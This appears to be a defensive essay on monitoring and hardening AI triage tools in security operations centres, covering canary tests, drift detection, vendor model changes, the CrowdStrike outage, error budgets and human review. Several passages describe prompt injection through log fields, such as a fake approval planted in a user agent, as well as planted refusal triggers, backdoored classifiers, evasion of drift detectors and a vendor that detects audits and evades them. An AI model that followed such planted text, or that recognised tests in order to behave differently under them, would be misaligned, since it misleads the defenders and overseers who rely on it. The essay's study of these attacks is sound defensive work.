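Disagreement between AI agents can be a useful sign of an attack. In data from Tsegai and colleagues, five ordinary agent designs built on the same language model disagreed about 167 of the 225 attack alerts but only 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Someone who read only the disputed alerts, a quarter of the total, would have found about three-quarters of the attacks, compared with 59.6 per cent for the best single design.

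Comparing the designs would never have revealed another 26 attacks, because all five missed them. Two systems would also produce fewer disagreements than five, so a team with one extra system shouldn't expect to do this well.

A team that compares two models to spot degradation needs to know how often they normally disagree. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which studies models that judge whether prompts are unsafe, recommends measuring this normal rate on harmless traffic and raising an alarm when disagreement stays above it. In its tests, a second model from the same family worked as well as one from a different family. But an attacker who targeted both models at once succeeded with 55 per cent of 20 prompts, or 46 per cent after excluding prompts that either model had already misjudged.

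It may be better to pair an AI analyst with an older rule-based system than with another language model. The older system will miss many attacks, but a false approval in a log entry can't change how it applies its rules.

### Reading closed alerts again

A team can also have people reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts its AI analyst closed. If they find no missed attacks in a sample of 300, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all closed alerts were missed attacks. If 1 per cent were, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be only about 5 per cent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

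A tool can miss a large share of real attacks even when only 1 per cent of its closures are wrong. Suppose an AI analyst triages the 10,098 alerts in the example and wrongly closes 40 of the 99 real threats, as the best of the five ordinary designs would. It has missed about two in five threats, but only about 0.4 per cent of its closures are wrong. A sample of 300 closures would have about a 30 per cent chance of containing none of the missed threats. The team would need to check about 750 closures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

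Investigating even 300 closures would take 375 hours at 75 minutes each, the average investigation time in the Prophet Security survey.

Reviewers make better use of their time when they check closures that are more likely to be wrong. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18 per cent) were attacks, compared with about 11 per cent of all closures. Attacks were far more common in that test than in a real SOC, so both rates are much higher than a real SOC should expect. A team that samples some groups more heavily has to adjust for this when it estimates the overall miss rate. Reviewers should also start from the original logs, not from the AI analyst's summary.

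Random sampling is an impractical way to find missed threats among events that never raised an alert. In the example with 80 per cent recall, 20 missed threats are spread among 989,921 such events. The team would have to investigate almost 150,000 events to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

### Refusals and suspicious text

Counting refusals and unfinished analyses takes much less work, because the software can record every one. Suppose a model that examines 100,000 files a day normally refuses about 100 of them, and attackers add text that makes it refuse another 100. The count doubles, while chance alone would move it by only about ten, which makes this a clearer sign of trouble than most.

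The team should count refusals, timeouts, crashes and badly formatted answers separately, because a file can go unexamined either through an outage or because an attacker planted a question about weapons in it to make the model refuse. These counts don't include cases where the model confidently gives a wrong answer.

Defenders can get a warning before anything fails by searching the tool's inputs for text addressed to a model. If the number of log entries containing such text rises from ten a week to 500, somebody is probably trying to influence the AI analyst, even if every attempt has failed. But the search doesn't show whether the attempts did any harm, and it can miss encoded text and believable lies, so a low count doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

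### When the threats change

Concept drift can make a tool much worse even if nobody changes it, because malware from 2026 differs from the 2024 malware that a classifier may have been trained on.

For years, researchers underestimated how much classifiers get worse over time because of how they tested them. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published results for Android malware detection, with scores as high as 0.99 out of 1, were inflated, partly because researchers had divided apps between training and testing without regard to date. A classifier could then be trained on malware from one year and tested on related malware from earlier years, which is easier than recognising something new.

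*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 per cent of them malware. With apps from all years mixed together, a well-known research classifier had an F1 score of 0.85. When it was trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from each later month in turn, its F1 score averaged 0.50 over four years.

Recall fell during the first two years, while precision remained stable. During that time, an average of 85 per cent of the apps the tool flagged were malware, but it caught only 49 per cent of the malware. A team that tracked only precision would have missed the decline.

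Few vendors would leave a model untouched for two years, so this overstates the decline most customers would see, but it does show which number falls first. It also means that canaries go out of date. A classifier trained on one member of a malware family will often recognise the others, so a tool can keep detecting old canaries while missing new threats. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites earlier research on Android apps, which found that harmless apps were not the main source of drift. If that holds for other files, updating the malicious canaries matters most.

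Checking for drift is hard when nobody yet knows which new files are malicious. A method called Transcend avoids this problem by measuring how well each new file fits the training examples of the class the model assigned to it. If the classifier calls an app harmless, for example, Transcend calculates what share of the harmless training apps are at least as unusual as the new one. A share of only 1 per cent means that the app fits the group badly and the verdict is unreliable. When the share falls below a chosen threshold, the system rejects the verdict and holds the app for a person to examine.

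In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested improved versions of the Transcend rejection system on five years of Android apps. Without rejection, the classifier's average F1 score was below 0.5. Two of the three versions kept the score above 0.8 for two years on the verdicts they accepted, and the classifier would have missed every malicious app that those two held back. The researchers set the system to reject at most 15 per cent of apps at the start, and the rate then rose slowly each year. A rising rejection rate is therefore a useful warning that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers. Rejections also create work, with an average of about 26 apps a day to handle in this test.

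An attacker can try to make malware look ordinary as well as harmless. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks that had to both fool a classifier and stay off the list of the 500 most unusual files, which a person would inspect. Against the Windows classifier alone, larger changes to the malware raised the success rate from about 78 to 100 per cent. With a drift detector called CADE added, larger changes eventually lowered the success rate, because heavily altered malware no longer resembled normal software and CADE picked it out.

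Transcendent, the improved version of Transcend, helped less in these tests. It relied on a file's distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless, so it could treat a verdict as reliable when an attacker had pushed malware far onto the harmless side. Drift detectors make some attacks harder, but a steady rejection rate doesn't rule out an attack.

Simpler monitors that watch only the inputs have a similar problem. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes a change in how often familiar behaviour occurs from a change in what the behaviour means. When the meaning changes, the data can look the same while the model's decisions become wrong, so these monitors can miss the failure. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such a change in fraud detection, where criminals copy the spending patterns of honest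 customers.

### Attack, drift, vendor or broken feed?

The team also needs to know why a tool is getting worse, because retraining won't repair a broken feed and may make poisoning worse. In May 2025, *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* announced guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on protecting the data behind AI systems. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle* summarises the guidance's rule of thumb that gradual changes usually mean drift, while abrupt ones can be a sign of poisoning.

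How suddenly a tool gets worse is a reasonable first clue to whether it is under attack, but not a reliable one. A broken feed or a vendor's update can also cause an abrupt change, and a patient attacker can poison a model slowly. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning on networks of connected devices, found that few alarms from a standard drift detector coincided with poisoning. When the attack changed labels, there was no clear overlap.

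Drift and attacks can overlap as causes of a tool's decline. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often upload early versions to public scanners and modify them until no scanner detects them. To the defender, this looks like drift, even though the developers caused it deliberately.

Canaries can narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Old canaries | Recent real threats | Further check |
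|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Don't arrive, or the tool lacks the records to judge them | Missed | Count the records from each source |
| Vendor's change | Some verdicts change on the same day | Some missed | Ask the vendor what changed |
| Concept drift | Mostly still pass | Missed more often over time | Look for a rising rejection rate |
| Evasion or prompt injection | Still pass | Altered items missed | Look for what the missed items have in common |
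| Poisoning | May still pass | Depends on what the attacker taught the model | Compare with a model from before the suspect data |

The feed is the easiest to check and should usually be checked first. Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest that a broken feed could be very hard to spot from an AI analyst's decisions. One design dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. For harmless alerts, finding nothing changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the five designs. If a feed broke and every search came back empty, the agent might therefore dismiss most attacks while its handling of ordinary alerts looked normal. The researchers didn't cut off a feed to test this, and the gap for attack alerts may arise partly because some attacks leave fewer records and are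 harder to judge. Their test software distinguished failed searches from searches that ran properly and found nothing, and a live tool should do the same.

A vendor's change is harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's admission that its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

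According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate product changes made its programming agent worse for different users at different times in March and April 2026, which looked like general, inconsistent decline. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from one of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, but a broader set of tests later measured a 3 per cent drop. None of this involved an attacker or a security product. Still, if the model's own maker can take weeks to notice such a problem, a SOC that buys an AI analyst built on another company's model shouldn't assume that the vendor will notice first.

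An unchanged version number doesn't prove that a tool still works as well as it did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers may alter the software, hardware or even the model behind a service that customers expect to stay the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about services that keep their name and date label while their configuration changes.

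Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect such changes. They search for short inputs to which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the two words stop appearing. They monitored 53 model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model. Hourly checks would cost an average of about $0.52 a year for each service.

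The method can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has got better or worse. About a fifth of the services examined had no suitable inputs. The method also requires direct access to the model. Customers of a finished triage product may see only its verdicts, in which case they would have to rely on canaries and on asking the vendor.

If the feed and the model are unchanged, the team should look for something the missed items share, such as a phrase, a sender or an unusual file structure. With an AI analyst, the team can remove a suspicious passage and run the item again. If the verdict repeatedly switches from harmless to malicious, that is good evidence that the passage caused the miss. The passage may still be the cause if the verdict stays the same, because Dai and Guerra-Manzanares found that removing planted text can also remove a clue the model needed.

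### Attackers who recognise the canaries

Canary tests work only if the tool treats canaries like everything else. An attacker who disguises a file or puts false information in a log doesn't need to know which items are canaries, because the attack affects only the attacker's own items and the canaries still pass. For these attacks, the bigger problem is that the canaries may not resemble what the attacker sends.

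An attacker's ability to recognise canaries matters more when the attacker can also influence the tool itself. A poisoner who knew the canaries could make sure that the poisoned model still handled them correctly. A classifier with a backdoor like the one Severi and colleagues built would pass most ordinary canaries even if the attacker knew nothing about them.

An intruder who can read the SOC's records could also disguise an attack as a canary test. If the tests arrive at nine every morning from the same address and analysts are used to closing them unread, they may do the same with an alert for a real attack that looks like a test. Analysts should therefore check each apparent test against a list of real ones before dismissing it.

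Vendors may have a reason to recognise tests too. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, consider a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model but reroutes requests when it detects a test. They designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns. A SOC can do the same by basing canaries on its own recent cases, changing the names and wording, and sending them at random times. It should also keep them out of the tool's training data and stored lessons, or the tool may learn the answers.

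If the team replaces canaries often, they become harder to recognise, but the team can't compare the same items over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* suggests a similar rotation for second classifiers, but nobody has tested whether it works for them. A sensible compromise is to keep half the canaries secret and unchanged to detect changes in the tool, and to replace the other half regularly to measure recall on current threats. With 50 in each half, the standard error is about 3.1 points, so a 10-point drop in either half would still be more than three standard errors.

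## Engineering these tools to keep working, and the CrowdStrike outage

Defence tools can also fail without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its endpoint protection product, which crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Ordinary engineering practices would have contained this failure. These practices also suit AI tools, but they need additions because an AI tool can fail without crashing anything.

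### One input too few

Falcon's sensor, the software that runs on each computer, contains trained models. It also uses detection rules that CrowdStrike sends out between software releases to protect customers against new attack techniques. The faulty file held rules of this kind, and the trained models played no part in the crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. In February 2024 the company released a sensor with a new type of rule for monitoring the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to one another. The rule type was defined with 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to check the value. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a particular value there. When the sensor tried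 to check it, it read past the end of its list of inputs and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system.

Several checks could have caught the mistake:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule matched any value |
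| Earlier rules sent to customers | They also had wildcards there |
| Validation of the new file | The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs |
| Windows certification of the sensor | It used the rule files that existed at the time |

Three of the five safeguards relied on the same wildcard, so together they gave little more protection than one would have. Only the validator examined the new rule, and it compared the rule with a written definition rather than with the software that would run it.

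CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

The company then corrected the count, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It began testing every new rule before release and sending rules to a few computers first, then to larger groups. It also gave customers more control over where and when they receive new rules, and two outside firms started reviewing the code.

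With the length check, a sensor that finds too few inputs will no longer crash, but the rule that needed the missing input presumably still won't work. If nobody counts these errors, the failure could go unnoticed, unlike a crash.

### Small groups first

In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to a small group of computers, watches for problems, and then either moves on to a larger group or goes back to the previous version. Engineers often call the first small trial "canary testing", as CrowdStrike does. It differs from sending a tool items with known verdicts.

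If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers, then 100,000, then a million and then everyone, waiting an hour after each group, the damage would have stopped at 1,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The fault would have appeared within the first hour because the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported a message between programs.

The drawback is that the last group gets its protection three hours late, which can matter a great deal. The Bad Rabbit ransomware had nine victims in the 14 minutes before Microsoft's cloud service began blocking it. A vendor facing a similar attack could reasonably cut the wait to ten minutes, but skipping the first group altogether would save too little time to justify the risk.

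Staging works best against failures that are easy to notice. CrowdStrike says it should catch, for example, crashes, sudden increases in false alarms, and poor performance. A new model that misses more threats causes none of these, so it could pass through every group unnoticed. For an AI tool, each group therefore needs canary tests as well as a waiting period.

Rollback has a similar limit. A vendor that has kept the old model can restore it in minutes, but the alerts that the bad model closed stay closed. The tool should record which version gave each verdict, so that the SOC can find those alerts and run them again. If a bad model handled 10,000 alerts a day for five days, the SOC would have 50,000 to rerun. At five seconds each, ten copies of an AI analyst would need about seven hours. At an assumed price of one cent per analysis, the rerun would cost $500, which is little compared with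 the cost of leaving an intruder undisturbed.

### When somebody else changes the model

An AI tool can change without its customer installing anything, because the vendor may replace the model, edit its standing instructions, change a threshold or add a filter. CrowdStrike's customers were in much the same position, since new rule files changed what the sensor did without changing its version number.

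One remedy is to let the customer choose a dated version of the model, which the vendor keeps running until the customer agrees to move. The agreement has to cover the instructions, thresholds and filters too, because a change to any of them can alter verdicts. It also needs an end date, because concept drift makes a fixed malware classifier miss more malware over time. Keeping old models running costs the vendor money, a cost the customer will probably end up paying.

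Before moving to a new version, the customer should run a regression test, which puts the same items through both versions to find anything that used to work and no longer does. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from NIST, explain that this matters more for AI than for most software because it can be difficult or impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result.

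Here is an invented test with 1,000 malicious canaries:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 930 | 20 |
| Old version missed | 30 | 20 |

The new version misses 20 threats that the old one caught, even though recall rises from 95 to 96 per cent. If most of those 20 threats are phishing emails, a SOC that bought the tool to triage phishing should refuse the update, or at least keep the old version for that job.

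Running 1,000 canaries through both versions three times costs only $60, at one cent per canary for each pass. Most of the expense is the labour of preparing them, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each, and somebody then has to keep replacing the old ones.

None of this works if the customer doesn't know a change is coming, so the contract should require notice. Two weeks might be enough for a routine change, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes. Many AI analysts run on another company's model, and their vendors can pass on only as much notice as they receive. Megas and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data and to help when an AI tool is involved in an incident. These requirements are worth having, but a disclosure at the time of purchase won't tell the customer about a change made six months later.

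### A budget for missed threats

A team also has to decide in advance how much failure it will accept. Otherwise, it will argue over whether each bad result is bad enough to act on. Companies that run large websites do this by setting a service-level objective, a target for measured performance over a set period. The error budget is the number of failures the target permits.

Suppose a SOC sends its triage tool 1,000 malicious canaries over 30 days, about 33 a day, and sets an objective of 95 per cent recall. The budget is 50 misses. At the 51st, the tool loses the right to act by itself for the rest of the period, although it can still rank alerts and write summaries. How soon this happens depends on how bad the tool has become:

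| Actual recall | Expected misses in 30 days | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | Less than one month in 1,000 |
| 95% | 50 | Nearly half of all months |
| 90% | 100 | Around day 15 |
| 60% | 400 | Around day 4 |
| 0% | 1,000 | Day 2 |

As the second row shows, a tool that exactly meets its objective will still exceed the budget nearly half the time by chance, so the team should set the objective a little below what the tool normally achieves.

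The fourth row is more worrying because a tool that suddenly starts missing 40 per cent of threats keeps its powers for almost four days. A second rule, which removes the tool's powers after seven misses in one day, fixes this. A fall to 60 per cent recall would almost certainly trigger the rule on the first day, while a tool with 95 per cent recall would trigger it by chance about once in 950 days.

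Recall alone is a poor objective, since a tool that called everything malicious would score 100 per cent. The team also needs a budget for false alarms on harmless canaries, and should count a refusal or a timeout on a malicious canary as a miss. Separate budgets make it clearer which of the tool's powers to remove. If it misses too many threats, it should no longer close alerts, but it can still quarantine suspicious emails. If it raises too many false alarms, it should lose the power to quarantine and can go on closing alerts.

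The main drawback of suspending the tool is that people have to do its work. If it normally closes 1,000 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the team has to find about 83 extra hours a day. Most teams can't, so they should decide beforehand which alerts they will leave unread. Otherwise, they will be tempted to turn the tool back on to clear the queue, even if nobody has fixed it.

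An error budget also misses attacks that don't affect the canaries, such as one disguised file or one false approval in a log, so the tool's design has to deal with those.

### Building for hostile input

Take an alert about repeated attempts to break into a company's database through its website. The AI analyst thinks that the company's own security staff are running an authorised test. This may well be true, because such tests happen all the time. The evidence might look like this:

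| Evidence | Where it came from | Could an intruder have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the SOC manager approved the test | The user agent in the web server's log | Yes, easily |
| A ticket scheduling a test for today | The company's change records | Only with access to a staff account |
| The address of the company's testing machine | The network connection | Hard to fake |
| A list showing that the security team owns that machine | The company's equipment register | Only with access to a staff account |

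If the software keeps the second column attached to each item, it can apply a simple rule, without a model, that no verdict of "harmless" may rest on something an outsider could have written. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving the origin of each field through to the analyst's screen. The labels take up little space. Adding 20 bytes to each of 20 fields in a million daily events adds 400 megabytes a day. But somebody has to change every program that handles the logs, and many of them merge the fields early on.

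Pandey and Bhujang would also make the model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless", and forbid it from recommending no action unless the evidence is explicit and software can check it. In the example, the model would cite the ticket, and ordinary software would look it up and confirm that it covers this machine on this day. A fake approval in the user agent would fail this check even if it had changed the model's verdict.

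This is probably the most useful of the design changes. It depends only on the intruder being unable to edit the company's records, so it can work even if the lie misleads the model. A similar check stopped every unsafe action in the *NetInjectBench* experiment. The weak point is that a model can cite a real ticket for a different test, so the software has to compare details as well as confirm that the ticket exists.

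The rule makes more work for analysts, because many harmless alerts have no clear record to explain them. If 5 per cent of 10,000 harmless alerts a day lacked evidence that software could check, analysts would have 500 more to review. Many SOCs would have only enough staff to apply the rule to severe alerts.

The mildest way to keep hostile content apart from instructions is to escape it, which means converting special characters so that attackers can't use them to imitate the log's own markers. This adds almost no overhead, and Pandey and Bhujang advise doing it by default. It should help against a fake end-of-log marker, but not against a statement that the manager approved the activity, which needs no special characters.

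A stronger version uses two models. The first reads the hostile text but can only answer fixed questions about it, such as whether it contains a database command. The second receives only those answers and decides what to do. An attacker can still trick the first model into giving a wrong answer, but can't pass a message to the second. This design roughly doubles the time and cost of handling each alert, and loses any detail that the fixed questions don't cover.

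SentinelLABS goes further and advises builders of triage tools to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. For a malware file, that could mean giving the model only what a sandbox recorded when it ran the file. As with log filters, this discards some text that is evidence.

Independent detectors help because an attacker has to fool two different systems, but combining them can also add false alarms. In the base-rate example, a detector with 99 per cent recall missed one threat a day and raised 9,999 false alarms. Adding a second, equally good detector with independent errors, and alerting when either fires, would cut misses to about one threat every 100 days but increase false alarms to 19,898 a day. Real detectors share training data and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

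It makes more sense to use the second detector only on alerts that the AI analyst would close. If it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless closures a day, people would have 100 more alerts to review. At 75 minutes each, these would still take 125 hours, so here too a team would have to start with the severe alerts.

### What to do when there is no answer

Failing closed is the safe default, but it delays legitimate files when the tool itself breaks down. Suppose a company receives 100,000 attachments a day and the model that scans them stops for an hour. About 4,200 attachments pile up. A sandbox that can open 500 an hour would need more than eight hours to clear them, even if it had no other files to process, and the backlog could include a contract that a customer needs that day.

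An attacker may be able to cause such a backlog on purpose. If it disrupts work enough, a manager will order the filter to let everything through. A team that plans only for failing closed may therefore end up failing open during an attack.

A fallback avoids most of this. While the model is down, an older classifier could let through plain text and images from regular correspondents and hold the dangerous types (programs, scripts and Office files with macros). Most mail would still be delivered, though the classifier would miss some threats that the model would have caught.

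It also matters what the tool holds up when it fails. Delaying an email for an hour is a nuisance, while stopping a hospital's computers can be dangerous. The CrowdStrike crash was in effect an extreme case of failing closed, because computers that couldn't start couldn't run any software, malicious or not. A security product that can't read one of its own rules should skip the rule, report the error prominently and keep the computer running.

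### Limits on acting alone

An AI tool that can take action can also cause an outage by itself. If it wrongly flags a printer driver as malware, as Microsoft's antivirus software did in 2013, it can remove the driver from every computer in a company within minutes. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use the tool to cause such an outage.

It helps to sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily somebody could undo it. One possible set of limits looks like this:

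| Action | If the tool is wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank an alert | Someone reads it later than they should | None |
| Close a minor alert | The team may miss a threat | Evidence that software can check |
| Close a severe alert | The team may miss a serious intrusion | A person decides |
| Quarantine an email | The recipient waits | Up to 200 a day |
| Cut a laptop off from the network | One person can't work | Up to five an hour |
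| Shut down a server or delete files | Business stops, or data is lost | A person decides |

The numerical caps limit the damage a mistake can do before somebody checks, though they don't make the tool more accurate. But a real attack may require more actions than the cap allows. If ransomware reaches 60 laptops at once, a tool that can isolate five an hour would take 12 hours to isolate them all, so the person on duty must be able to raise the cap quickly.

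Separate software should enforce these limits. Writing them into the model's instructions is much weaker, because an attacker can plant text that the model may follow instead. The tool also shouldn't have permission to edit its own limits, delete logs or change the rules that other detectors use.

A limit based on the model's own confidence is easy to build and worth having, but it mainly catches cases where the model is unsure, and an attacker's cover story works by making the model confident. In Canale's simulations, such a limit recovered only some of the missed attacks.

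### What NIST asks for

NIST has two voluntary publications on these subjects. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks also describes ways to reduce or manage their effects. According to the summary in the OECD's policy database, Vassilev and colleagues want to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for writing a contract or a test plan than as a checklist. A draft of the next edition came out on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on AI agents and the corresponding defences.

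The Cyber AI Profile is closer to a checklist. Megas and colleagues go through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework and add suggestions about AI, including a column for organisations that use AI in their defence. Each outcome has a proposed priority, from 1 for the most urgent to 3 for "foundational", which they stress does not mean low. These suggestions bear most directly on reliability:

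| Suggestion for AI used in defence | Priority of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Track versions of model configurations, prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules | 1 |
| Assign responsibility for actions such as automated blocking | 1 |
| Use human checks, and confidence thresholds that show when an output is reliable enough to act on | 2 |
| Measure precision, recall and how often people override the tool | 2 |
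| Define conditions for disabling the AI's autonomy | 2 |
| Require vendors to disclose model and data scope | 2 |
| Keep tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files | 3 |

The draft fits well with the practices above, and asking teams to measure recall would already improve on what most of them do. But its suggestions are brief. The one on recall sets no target, and the one on autonomy doesn't specify the conditions. An error budget is one way to supply both. Backups also seem to deserve more than a 3, since a team without a validated earlier version has nothing to go back to.

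Megas and colleagues also repeat Giovanni's old warning that repeated false alarms can teach a detector to ignore a real attack. They suggest either not letting such a tool learn continuously or checking the data before the tool learns from it.

The profile is unfinished. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft during the year. It held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's page still listed only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". By then the page was titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", although the page still covers companies that use only ordinary machine learning. A company that writes the draft into its contracts should expect the details to change.

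### Is human review a safeguard or a bottleneck?

Nearly all of this advice includes sending difficult cases to a person. Megas and colleagues recommend that a person check for missed threats and false alarms before anyone makes a decision about risk. Pandey and Bhujang think that for severe alerts a language model should only advise. The case for involving a person is strong. A person can phone the accountant and ask whether the invoice was expected, and no text in the invoice can prevent that. A person also won't be fooled by the same planted sentence 10,000 times, and can take responsibility for shutting down a server.

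Critics answer that people are too slow and too few. A ransomware attack can spread in minutes, while an average investigation takes more than an hour, and attackers can lengthen the queue of investigations.

Executives appear to have a much more favourable view of AI security tools than the analysts who use them do. In a survey summarised by Help Net Security, 71 per cent of executives believed that AI had significantly improved productivity across their security teams, but only 22 per cent of analysts agreed. The summary gives no sample size, and the figures concern productivity rather than safety. Still, the difference matters because executives usually decide how much review to pay for.

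The reviewer may also not really check the actions, which is a worse problem than slowness. Somebody who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. That is enough time to read little more than the tool's own summary, which an attacker may have corrupted. The review then delays the company's actions and adds very little safety.

So the critics are right that people shouldn't have to approve everything, but the supporters are right that people should review severe alerts and actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, 20 of them hard to reverse, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 50 hours. Reviewing the 20 beforehand and a random tenth of the other 280 afterwards would take eight hours, or one person's working day. The reversible actions would go ahead without delay, and the sample would give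 an estimate of how often they are wrong.

A company can also test whether its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones. The override rate that Megas and colleagues suggest tracking is hard to interpret alone, because a low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted errors are an effective safeguard, but if they catch only five, the company should give them fewer cases and more time, and should stop counting their approval as a check until they catch more.
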